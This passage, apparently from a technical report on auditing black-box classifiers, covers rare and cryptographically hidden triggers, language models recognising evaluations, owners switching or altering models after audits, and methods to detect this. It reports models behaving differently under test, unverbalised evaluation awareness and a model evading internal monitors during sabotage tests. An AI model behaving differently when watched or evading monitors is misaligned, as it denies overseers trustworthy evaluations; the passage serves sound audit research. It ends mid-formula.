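Context can also vary during the audit, for example if the lender sends each application to one of two servers that run different versions. The same input may then get different answers, so the classifier is no longer a function of x, as the theorem requires it to be. The auditor's estimated approval rates approach an average over the contexts that occurred. She can check for this by sending the same input repeatedly. If a context that changes the answer comes up at random 5% of the time, 59 repeats have a 95% chance of revealing it. Repeating an input cannot reveal a context that stays fixed throughout the audit.

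### How much can rare triggers hide?

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studied how wrong an evaluator can be about a model whose bad behaviour is rare in testing and common in use. The model computes a yes-or-no variable z(x) from its input, and the inputs with z(x) = 1 form the trigger set. This set makes up at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of inputs in use. On all other inputs, the unsafe model gives the same answers as a safe one. For example, a self-driving car might be tested on data that include very little snow, but its owner might drive only in a snowy region.

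The variable z depends only on x, so this is formally the small-region problem, although Srivastava calls z "latent". The results also apply to hidden context with a small change, described below.

Loss measures how bad an answer is, from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and the rest. The unsafe model's average loss in use therefore differs from the safe model's by at least δL. Srivastava's first theorem concerns an evaluator who draws m independent test inputs and estimates the average loss in use. For at least one of the two models, her expected error is at least

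$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The proof has three parts:

1. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no query lands in the trigger set, and both models return the same answers.
2. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, the evaluator can then only guess which one she has, and she is wrong half the time.
3. A wrong guess puts her estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two losses, so it is off by at least δL/2.

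When the answers are identical, any estimate between the two losses has errors on the two models that add up to δL, so the average error is δL/2, twice the bound of δL/4.

Suppose the lender wrongly refuses everyone in a region that contains 20% of real applicants, but each of the auditor's queries has a probability of only 0.00001 of falling there. If she sends 10,000 queries, the expected number in the region is 0.1. The table applies the bound to this example as she sends more queries, with L = 1.

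| Queries | Expected exposures, mε | Chance of seeing none | Least expected error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 1.8 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.0002 |

For small ε, the bound depends on m and ε only through their product mε. While mε stays of order one, the bound is a fixed fraction of δL, however large m is. For example, if mε is at most 1/6, the evaluator's expected error is at least 5/24 of δL. If the region were ten times rarer, every row of the table would need ten times as many queries.

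### Choosing queries adaptively

Srivastava's second theorem shows that choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't help an auditor find triggers that are scattered at random. The construction uses a hash function to assign each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. The numbers for any m inputs are independent of each other, so the auditor can't use earlier answers to predict where the triggers are. Each query hits a trigger with probability ε, whatever the auditor's strategy, and the chance of a hit in m queries is at most mε.

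The resulting lower bound on the error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon)$$

This bound has ε where the first has δ. With 10,000 queries and ε = 0.00001, the lower bound on expected error is 0.0002 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the first bound. Randomly scattered triggers are on average as rare in use as they are in testing, so missing them hardly affects the estimated loss. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adaptive queries fail against triggers that are common in use. Snowy roads are a recognisable category, and an evaluator who thinks of snow can test for it directly.

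### A trigger protected by cryptography

In Srivastava's third theorem, the trigger is practically absent from testing but always present in use. Each input has two parts, which for a lender might be an application number and a long code. The classifier behaves harmfully only if a secret function turns the code into the application number. Suppose the lender's website attaches a matching code to every real application, so that δ = 1. If the number and the code are each 128 bits long, an auditor who makes up both has about a 3 in 10^39 chance of a match.

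The proof assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist. Such a function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret, called the trapdoor. The assumption is standard in cryptography but unproven. The theorem also requires that the auditor can't compute the function in the easy direction. If she could, she would pick any code, compute the number that goes with it, and send the two together.

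These assumptions aren't quite sufficient, because a one-way function can have predictable values at a few points. RSA, the best-known candidate, always maps 1 to 1, so an auditor could set off the trigger by entering 1 in both fields. The owner needs a function whose values are all unpredictable without the key. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function, so the conclusion still holds. But an auditor who obtains a single real application can resubmit it with its code, and the theorem rules this out only by assuming she has no access to data from the classifier's use.

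### What the limits leave open

Srivastava notes that the theorems concern worst-case models and don't imply that models trained in the ordinary way contain such triggers. It is not known whether training or architecture can rule them out, or whether any testing method gets close to the lower bounds. One extension covers triggers whose effects are only partly visible, with c = 1 for full visibility. Its bound for adaptive queries contains the factor 1 − c, which is zero at c = 1. The paper claims that the bound reproduces the second theorem at that value, so this part needs correcting.

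The first theorem's argument becomes stronger when the context lies outside the input. If no query can produce the context, ε is zero and the factor (1 − ε)^m stays at 1, however many queries the auditor sends and however she chooses them. An auditor without an account gets identical answers from the lender that applies an age limit to existing customers and from one that ignores age. The approval gap between age groups is 20 percentage points at the first lender and zero at the second, so whatever gap she reports is wrong by at least 10 points for one of them.

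### Do language models recognise tests?

Research on large language models provides evidence that answers can depend on hidden context in practice. Many models can distinguish a test from ordinary use, and how a model classifies its situation can affect its behaviour. The tester's wording influences that classification, but she neither sets it directly nor sees it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Among commercial models, the newest from each company did best. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) found a sharper contrast with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which classified at least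 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

Testers can't rely on a model's unprompted output to show that it has recognized a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anthropic, which develops Claude, described evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and not always verbalized.

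A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognising a test and changing behaviour in response can diverge substantially. OpenAI has said that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic reported hints of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but it appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour. Because the size of the effect varies from model to model, a test may still be informative when the model recognises it.

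### Replaying real traffic

The most direct remedy is to test the classifier on real cases. This restores the assumption that inputs and contexts have the same distribution in the audit as in use, so a trigger that is common in use is equally common in the audit.

Williams and colleagues did this by taking users' conversations with an earlier model, removing the last response, and having the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as evaluations, close to the rate for real ones. Across several releases, the researchers looked at types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

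The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which remained even though the conversations were real.

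The same can happen when an auditor replays a lender's applications from last month. If the lender has removed account numbers to protect privacy, every applicant will look new, and the auditor will again miss the age limit for existing customers. Old traffic also stops being representative when the mix of users changes.

Rare failures remain hard to find. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the lowest frequency its experiments could measure was 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

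Outside auditors seldom have access to private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, to predict how often three recent models would misbehave. Their predictions were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agentic use, where a model carries out tasks with tools, because WildChat contains few examples of such use.

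### Setting the context at random

If the auditor knows which contexts might matter, she can set them herself. She might open accounts with the lender, build up a payment history on some of them, and toss a coin before each query to decide whether to apply as an existing customer. She records the account status as another feature. This moves z into x and restores the assumption that the answer is a function of what she can see.

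With account status included, a tree with three splits reproduces the lender's decisions exactly. It tests income first, then whether the applicant is an existing customer, and then age. If the auditor randomised the status but forgot to record it, she would find that applicants with high incomes and ages of 0.5 or below were approved about half the time, with no visible reason. She would then at least have a reason to look for a missing feature.

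The coin toss keeps the effects of different contexts separate. If she sent all her applications from existing customers in the evening, she couldn't tell the effect of having an account from the effect of the time. She can also randomise many contexts at once. With ten yes-or-no contexts, each value occurs in half of her queries and each pair of values in a quarter, so a rule that depends on one or two of them would soon show up. But a rule that requires one particular combination of all ten affects only 1 query in 1,024, so it is a small region like the one at the start of this section.

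Randomising works only for contexts that the auditor can think of and control. She can't create a ten-year account history during a three-month audit or choose which version of the model the lender will run next year.

### Monitoring decisions in use

Monitoring after deployment uses data from real decisions, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that testing and use share a context. If the lender gives her the inputs and outcomes of real applications, she can run her tree on each input and look for disagreements. In the example with existing customers, the tree agreed with every answer during the audit but is wrong about 10% of real applicants. The probability of at least one disagreement in the first 50 decisions is therefore more than 99%. A less faithful tree would also disagree with some answers during the audit, so she would look for a higher rate of disagreement after deployment.

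By then, the lender has already refused some people under a rule that she missed. Monitoring also depends on recognising bad behaviour when it occurs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools. It also reports that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit certain kinds of sabotage. The company cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

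### Looking inside the model

Inspecting the model's internals can show the auditor which context the model is responding to. In the lender's case, the code would show that the program looks up the applicant's account. A neural network has no line of code that shows this, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites evaluation awareness as a growing problem for black-box tests of behaviours such as deception.

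Srivastava's final theorem gives a sample size for estimating the average loss in use with a probe. If the probe correctly classifies 90% of trigger inputs and 90% of other inputs, the auditor needs about 62,000 inputs from use and another 62,000 from testing to keep the error within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the formula that corrects for the probe's mistakes is wrong in general. If triggers make up 10% of inputs, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, the true average loss is 10%, but the formula gives 1.2% even with unlimited data. An auditor who has real inputs and can judge the answers doesn't need the formula, because averaging the loss over about 740 real inputs achieves the same accuracy.

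An auditor can inspect only the parts of the system that the owner hands over. If a separate program chooses which model handles each application, an auditor who examines one of those models won't find the rule for choosing between them.

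## How much can the owner change the model after the audit?

An owner can also replace the model once the audit is over. Suppose the lender answers every query truthfully, passes, and then switches to a classifier that refuses more older applicants. The auditor could send the same inputs again and compare the new answers with the old ones, but she won't detect the switch if the new classifier gives the same answers on those inputs.

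Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, turned this problem into a game:

1. The owner declares a class of models H, such as linear classifiers or trees of limited depth. Its own model h belongs to H.
2. The auditor sends queries, and may choose each one in light of earlier answers. The owner answers them with h. (False answers during the audit are a separate problem.)
3. The owner may then switch to any model in H that gives the same answers as h on every input the auditor sent.

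The inputs she sent are the audit set S. The models the owner may switch to are the version space:

$$\mathcal H(h,S)=\{h'\in\mathcal H:\ h'(x)=h(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\}$$

The diameter of the version space is the largest difference in the fairness measure μ between any two of its models:

$$\mathrm{diam}_\mu=\max_{h',h''\in\mathcal H(h,S)}|\mu(h')-\mu(h'')|$$

Here μ is the demographic parity gap, and its sign shows which group does better. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if the auditor's estimate is within ε of μ for every model in the version space. If the diameter is at most 2ε, she can achieve this by reporting the midpoint of the range of gaps. Yan and Zhang assume that she knows the distribution of applicants and their groups, and lacks only the model's answers.

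### Auditing 200 of 1,000 applicants

Suppose the lender has 500 older and 500 younger applicants. The auditor picks 100 from each group at random, and the lender approves 60 of the 100 in each group. The declared class can fit any labels, so it contains a model for every possible combination of approvals and refusals for the 1,000 people.

After the audit, the lender must keep its answers for 200 people but can change the other 800. It could approve anywhere from 60 to 460 older applicants, which is 12% to 92% of them. The same range applies to younger applicants. The gap could reach 80 percentage points in favour of either group, so the diameter is 1.6.

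The same audit estimates the original model's gap to within about 12 points at 95% confidence. But to guarantee an estimate within 5 points for any later model, the auditor would have to query 950 of the 1,000 people.

This is far easier when the model class is simple. Suppose the lender has declared that it approves everyone above a single income threshold. The auditor can sort the 1,000 applicants by income and find the threshold with ten queries by repeatedly halving the list. All models consistent with the answers she gets then make the same decision about each applicant, so the diameter is zero.

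### What a robust audit costs in queries

Yan and Zhang showed that, for a finite class, sampling from each group takes a number of queries of order

$$O\!\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal H|}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where |H| is the number of models in the class. With this many queries, the gap in the sample is probably close to the true gap for every model in H at once. A later model that gives the same answers has the same sample gap, so its true gap must also be close to the auditor's estimate. For an error of 5 points with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1,500 queries per group for one fixed model and 7,000 for a class of a million models. For the class that can fit any labels on 1,000 people, it gives about 279,000 per group, which is useless because each group has only 500 members.

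An auditor who chooses her queries well may need far fewer. Yan and Zhang defined the cost of a version space V as

$$\mathrm{Cost}(V)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\mathrm{diam}_\mu(V)\le 2\varepsilon\\[2pt] 1+\min_x\max_y \mathrm{Cost}(V[x,y]) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where V[x, y] contains the models in V that answer y on input x. The auditor picks the input that leaves her best off after the least helpful answer, and continues until the diameter is small enough. This takes at most Cost(H) queries, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer. With ε = 0.05, Cost(H) is 950 for the class that fits any labels and at most 10 for the single threshold.

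Computing Cost(H) means considering every possible sequence of queries and answers. A querying strategy is a decision tree in which each query is a test and each answer is a branch, and Cost(H) is the depth of the shallowest tree that works. Finding a tree of nearly minimal depth is known to be hard. Yan and Zhang used this to prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can approximate Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3 ln|H|, which is about 4 for a million models.

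They therefore proposed a third strategy, which trains surrogates from the declared class:

1. A learning algorithm proposes a surrogate that fits the answers so far.
2. The auditor trains two more models that agree with the surrogate on a small test set T, one with the largest gap possible and one with the smallest.
3. If their gaps differ by more than 2ε, she adds inputs to T on which at least one of the two disagrees with the surrogate, and repeats step 2.
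4. Once the gaps are close enough, she sends T to the owner. If every answer matches the surrogate's, she reports the midpoint of the two gaps. If not, she returns to step 1 with the new answers.

If the learning algorithm makes at most M mistakes, the number of queries is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\mathcal H)\cdot M\cdot\log\frac{|\mathcal H|M}{\delta}\cdot\log|\mathcal X|$$

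where |𝒳| is the number of possible inputs. The guarantee assumes that the training in step 2 really finds the extreme models. For neural networks, training might miss them, and the auditor would then think the owner had less room than it does.

The range between two extreme models is useful to an auditor even without the rest of the strategy. *Audit Me If You Can* uses constrained optimisation to compute an interval for a black-box language model's fairness measure, and actively selects further queries.

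### Why no strategy can beat random sampling

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if the class can fit any labelling, the diameter depends only on the share of each group that the auditor has queried:

$$\mathrm{diam}_\mu=2-\big(\Pr[x\in S\mid\text{group 1}]+\Pr[x\in S\mid\text{group 0}]\big)$$

In the case of the 1,000 applicants, this is 2 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.6. The proof has three steps:

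1. All models in the version space give the same answers on S, so people in the audit set contribute equally to every model's gap.
2. The class contains every labelling. One model in the version space therefore approves everyone in group 1 outside the audit set and refuses everyone in group 0 outside it, and another model does the reverse.
3. These two models have the largest and smallest possible gaps. The difference between them is the unqueried share of group 1 plus the unqueried share of group 0.

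The formula doesn't depend on which people the auditor picked within each group or on the owner's answers. Choosing people based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the answer for one person gives no information about any other. Random sampling leaves the same diameter if it picks the same number of people from each group.

How the queries are split between groups matters. If the groups have 100 and 900 members, querying 20% of each leaves a diameter of 1.6. Using the same 200 queries to cover all 100 members of the small group and 100 of the large one reduces it to 0.89. Random sampling can use the same split, so this doesn't contradict the theorem.

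The theorem also covers an auditor who doesn't know the owner's class, since she has to allow for every labelling.

Few real models can fit every possible labelling, so Godinot and colleagues considered a weaker condition, that the model class can fit any labels on the audit set while matching a chosen pattern elsewhere with a small error rate e. Their lower bound for this case is negative when the auditor queries the same share of two equal groups, so it is uninformative here. A direct calculation for the 1,000 applicants gives a diameter of at least 1.6 − 3.2e, or 1.44 if e is 5%. No class can have a diameter above 1.6, so even the best choice of 200 people lowers the diameter by at most 0.16 compared with a random choice.

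Choosing queries becomes more useful as the model class gets more limited. Godinot and colleagues illustrated this with a "dictionary", a model that stores m labels and refuses everyone else. If m is 300 and the auditor has found 120 approvals among the 200 people she queried, the owner has at most 180 approvals left to distribute. The diameter falls from 1.6 to 180/500 + 180/500 = 0.72. Each approval she finds leaves the owner with one fewer to distribute, so it helps to look for people the model approves.

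### Experiments with models of different capacity

Godinot and colleagues tested whether more flexible models are harder to audit in practice. They used 500 settings across linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, and treated each setting as a separate class.

They measured flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a class can fit random labels. For m inputs, it is

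$$R=\frac1m\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big]$$

where each label σ_i is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, and the model's answers use the same coding. A class that can match all the random labels scores 1. One that can match only 75% of them scores 0.5, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. They then measured manipulability as the average diameter left by random audits of 10% of the data.

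| Dataset | People | Prediction | Most flexible classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentPerf | 395 | passing an exam | complexity 1, diameter near its maximum |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | reoffending | complexity at most 0.2, much smaller effect |
| AdultIncome | 22,268 | income of at least $50,000 | complexity 1, diameter near its maximum |

On all three datasets, manipulability rose with complexity. Linear models and perceptrons had very low manipulability on the two larger datasets, whatever their settings. On the third, which covers only 395 students, even these simple models could fit the data closely and became harder to audit. Complexity was low on COMPAS, probably because some defendants have identical recorded features and a model must make the same prediction for them.

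The settings that predicted best on new data were usually not the most flexible. On COMPAS and AdultIncome, these settings had low complexity and a diameter near zero, so an owner who only wants an accurate model will often choose one that is easy to audit.

An owner who wants more room to change the model after the audit can get it with little loss of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues compared the most accurate class in each family with the most manipulable one, and the loss in test accuracy was under 1% in every case except trees and linear models on StudentPerf. These figures are for ordinary models from each class, before the owner makes any switch. A lender that used the whole diameter would approve nearly everyone in one group and refuse nearly everyone in the other, and would lose a great deal of money. The diameter is a limit on what the auditor can rule out, and a lender that cares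 about profit would probably stay well within it.

### Can the auditor protect against one kind of change?

The diameter counts changes in both directions, but a regulator may mainly fear that an existing gap will widen. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much of this risk remains when the owner can use any model. Let N be the number of people whose answers the owner could change to widen the gap, namely those it refuses in the favoured group and those it approves in the other. With B queries, the owner can still widen the gap by at least

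$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\right\}$$

where s_max is the size of the larger group. If the lender approves 300 of the 500 people in each group, N is 200 + 300 = 500. With 200 queries, the bound is 300/500, or 60 points, which the auditor achieves by spending every query on people counted in N. A random audit would typically leave 80 points.

This is consistent with the theorem on random sampling, because the diameter is 1.6 either way. The targeted audit limits a change in one direction to 60 points but allows 100 points in the other. Verma and colleagues describe their bound as tight for groups of equal size, but that holds only if the owner won't reverse the gap. If the owner might reverse it, the auditor cannot limit the change to less than 80 points here.

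Targeting also makes the audit set a poor sample. In this example, all 200 people would be refusals from one group or approvals from the other, so the sample would show a huge gap even though the model has none. If the auditor must query equal numbers from each group and estimate the true gap to within 5 points, the owner's remaining room to change the model rises from 60 points to 79.

In experiments with student, credit and COMPAS data, audit sets that targeted people near the decision boundary left less room for manipulation than random ones, and the advantage was greater for neural networks than for logistic regression. However, the method sorts everyone by the model's answers before choosing whom to audit. An auditor with limited queries doesn't have all those answers, though a surrogate tree could approximate them.

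### Does the tree still describe the later model?

Suppose the auditor's tree agrees with the lender's classifier on 95% of fresh inputs. That figure guarantees nothing about the next model if the lender can switch to any model that gives the same answers to the auditor's past queries. When income and age are continuous, those queries cover a negligible share of possible applicants, so the new classifier could disagree with the tree on practically all applicants.

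She can get a guarantee if the declared class is small. A later model gives the same answers on her test inputs, so the tree's measured fidelity to it is also 95%. With enough test inputs, measured fidelity is close to true fidelity for every model in the class at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ requires

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

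fresh test inputs. The table applies this with ε = 5 points and δ = 5%.

| What the owner may use later | Sufficient test inputs |
|---|---|
| only the audited model | about 740 |
| any tree up to four tests deep on 384 yes-or-no features | about 21,000 |
| any neural network with one fixed layout and 2,225 parameters of 32 bits each | about 10 million |

In each case, the tree would agree with the later model on at least 90% of inputs from P. The formula can overstate the number needed, especially for neural networks, where many parameter settings produce the same outputs. Even so, a good tree of the audited model limits what the later model can do only if a regulator restricts the owner to a model class of limited capacity.

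The auditor also has to know that the later model belongs to the class, and she can't establish this from its answers alone. A neural network could give the same answers as a small tree on every input she tests and different answers elsewhere.

### Restricting later models

A regulator could limit how much the owner can change the model by requiring a simple class, such as shallow trees or linear models. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, but in the experiments of Godinot and colleagues, the settings that predicted best often had low complexity. For example, the regulator could set a maximum depth for trees without dictating the rest of the model.

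Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that Yan and Zhang's rule can be too strict for such classes. If the audit set is large enough to reconstruct the model, an owner that must keep all the audited answers can change almost nothing. But a lender may have good reasons to update its model, for example after the market changes. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) makes the related point that a version space can leave out models with quite different answers but a similar fairness gap. Yan and Zhang's rule prevents nearly all changes to a linear model, but it hardly limits changes to a neural network.

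Ajarra and Basu propose instead that the owner disclose the class of models it wants to use next. The auditor then looks for models in that class with the same fairness gap as the audited one. The weaker version of the task is to find one such model, and the stronger version is to find all of them. Both are possible for any finite class, given enough samples. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* similarly argues that making an updated model match a surrogate on a large set of points restricts it more than the fairness measure requires.

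This works when the auditor checks only the gap between the two groups' approval rates. It works less well when the auditor has read a tree and approved its rules, because a new model can keep the same gap while accepting entirely different people. A lender could start treating an irrelevant trait, such as nail fungus, as a sign of creditworthiness without changing either group's approval rate.

Declaring a class in advance also gives the owner information. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues treat the declared class as one example of an auditor's prior, the set of models she would find believable. They prove that if this set contains a fair model, an owner who knows the set can always show the auditor a model that looks both fair and believable. They recommend that the auditor keep some labelled data private.

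### Repeat audits and commitment

Yan and Zhang's game ends after one audit, but a regulator can return with new inputs. Ordinary sampling is enough to measure the gap of the model in use at each new audit. The regulator can also compare the new answers with the old tree's, as in monitoring after deployment. If the tree has 95% fidelity and the model is unchanged, she expects about 10 disagreements in 200 new queries. If she finds 30, the model has almost certainly changed. She could miss a change that affects few people, and the owner can change the model again as soon as the audit ends.

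Repeating the old queries would also work better if the owner didn't know which inputs the auditor had used. Suppose the auditor has kept 200 randomly drawn inputs secret, along with their old answers, and a new model changes the answers for 2% of applicants. Sending those inputs again would have about a 98% chance of revealing the change. But the owner normally sees the queries it answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses cryptography to hide the auditor's inputs within a fixed set of candidates. The owner could still adjust its answers for every candidate, and if the candidates aren't representative, a model that passes the audit may still be unfair to other people.

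The strongest restriction is to commit the lender to the exact model that the auditor examined, provided that there is a technical way to check this. The class then has one member and the diameter is zero, so the auditor needs about 1,500 queries per group for an error of 5 points, no matter how flexible the model is. But the lender would need a new audit for every update. Ajarra and Basu note that comprehensive audits can take several months, so a lender that retrains every month would have to update less often or use unaudited models.

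## How can an auditor check that the answers come from the deployed model?

Suppose the lender sets up a separate address for the auditor's queries and runs a different classifier there from the one that decides real applications. Write f_audit for the classifier she queries and f_real for the one applicants face. The disagreement she cares about, between her tree and f_real, has two parts:

$$\Pr[\hat T(x)\ne f_{\text{real}}(x)]\;\le\;\Pr[\hat T(x)\ne f_{\text{audit}}(x)]+\Pr[f_{\text{audit}}(x)\ne f_{\text{real}}(x)]$$

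Fidelity measures only the first term on the right. The second term can be anything from 0 to 100%. Theorem 3.4 still holds, but it describes the exact greedy tree of f_audit.

The auditor can't find the substitution by studying the answers more closely. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that if the altered answers meet the fairness standard, an auditor with a single interface can't detect the alteration. An honest lender with a fair model could have sent the same answers. The auditor therefore needs either information that the lender doesn't control or a technical restriction on what the lender can do.

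### Small changes, different verdicts

The lender doesn't have to replace the whole classifier to change the result of a fairness audit. Suppose the auditor sends 400 queries, half from each group, and fails any lender whose demographic parity gap exceeds a tolerance ε. Each answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two altered answers can hide a gap that is one point too large. In general, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* shows that the owner must alter at least

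$$m\ge(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers, where d is the true gap on the audited inputs and n_min is the size of the smaller group. If that group has only 40 members, two answers can be enough to hide an excess of five points.

Two altered answers in 400 would hardly affect an extracted tree, because they change only 0.5% of the labels, far less than the usual disagreement between a small tree and its classifier. An auditor who reads the tree for its rules is therefore fairly safe from changes this small, but they could still alter a pass-or-fail result.

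Some evidence suggests that companies adapt to being watched. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used in its public library of advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official research interface and what users saw. These discrepancies don't prove intent, since an interface can also be out of date or faulty, but in either case a tree built from the interface's answers would misrepresent the deployed model.

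### What EU law lets auditors see

European law lets authorities demand more than a query interface. Article 72 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, lets the European Commission order very large online platforms and search engines to give it access to their databases and algorithms and to explain them. Article 74 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets national authorities request the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted checks based on data and documents or found them insufficient. The AI Act lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a lender could face such a request once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

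Outside researchers have weaker rights. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, but the platform supplies that data, as it does the answers to queries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that the rules should also guarantee auditors access to the interface that ordinary users see. Auditors could then compare what users see with what the platform gives them.

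### Comparing the audit with real decisions

The two-source audit makes this comparison even when the sources don't line up perfectly:

1. The auditor sends her queries to the audit interface.
2. She collects decisions from a source the owner isn't manipulating, such as the public website.
3. She works out what the audit interface should have answered in each of these cases, and counts the mismatches.
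4. If there are more mismatches than an honest owner would plausibly produce, she reports manipulation.

Step 3 is imperfect because the sources may record different things. For example, the audit interface might ask for an applicant's gender while the website asks only for a name. In their experiment, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed gender from the last letter of French first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. An honest owner would then produce mismatches in about 5.8% of cases. If the owner alters a share γ of the checked answers, and p is the accuracy of the matching, the mismatch rate becomes

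$$\gamma p+(1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

The table applies this to 127 checks. The auditor reports manipulation if she finds 13 or more mismatches, which limits false accusations to about 3%.

| Share of checked answers altered | Expected mismatches | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4 | 3% (false alarm) |
| 2% | 9.6 | 17% |
| 5% | 13.0 | 54% |
| 10% | 18.6 | 94% |
| 32% | 43.3 | over 99% |

The test gradually loses power as alterations get rarer, with no fixed rate below which it fails. Running more checks restores some of that power. With 1,000 checks, the test has about a 70% chance of detecting a 2% alteration rate.

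Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts income from US census data. The model gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the rate for men, well below the 80% that a common legal rule requires. When the simulated owner altered its answers at a rate of 32%, an auditor with one source wrongly concluded that the model was fair. The two-source audit detected the alterations 70% of the time with 127 checks. Their formula gives a detection rate of nearly 100%, as in the table. The difference may arise because the formula treats every checked answer as one the owner might have altered, while the simulated owner altered answers for only one group.

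Checks also use up queries that could have measured fairness. In one split of a 750-query budget, about 340 checks detected the manipulation every time, but the fairness measure had a margin of error of 57%.

The auditor has to estimate the accuracy of her matching from outside data, such as a census. If she relied on the lender's figures, the lender could claim that names reveal gender only 66% of the time. She would then expect mismatches in 34% of cases, so an alteration rate of 32% would look normal.

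She also assumes that the lender treats her like any other visitor to its public website. She can make herself harder to recognise, for example by varying her network address, but she can't be certain this works.

A mismatch can occur without deception. The lender that applies an age limit only to existing customers may run the real classifier in its audit interface, but the interface treats every invented applicant as new, so its answers differ from about 10% of real decisions. An auditor using the test would very likely conclude that this lender had manipulated its answers. She would be wrong, but she would have learned that her tree doesn't describe the decisions applicants receive.

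### Checking answers against known outcomes

An auditor with no access to real decisions may still know how a good classifier should label certain cases. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor a private set of labelled cases, such as past applicants who did or didn't repay. She sends these cases to the owner and counts the errors in the answers. A competent, honest owner should make few errors, and one who changes answers to close a gap will usually make more, so the auditor reports manipulation if the count exceeds a limit.

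Whether this test works depends on the auditor's labels. Let δ be the distance from her labels to the nearest set of answers with no gap between the groups, and let τ be the largest distance she accepts as honest. If the two groups repaid at the same rate, δ is zero and the test has no power, because altering an unfair model's answers to close the gap never moves them further from her labels. If δ equals τ, she always detects the alteration.

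Between these extremes, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the chance of detection for n answers by assuming that every set of answers within τ of the labels is equally likely to be the honest model's:

$$P=\frac{\int_a^{\pi/2}\sin^n t\,dt-\cos a\,\sin^{n-1}a}{W_n}$$

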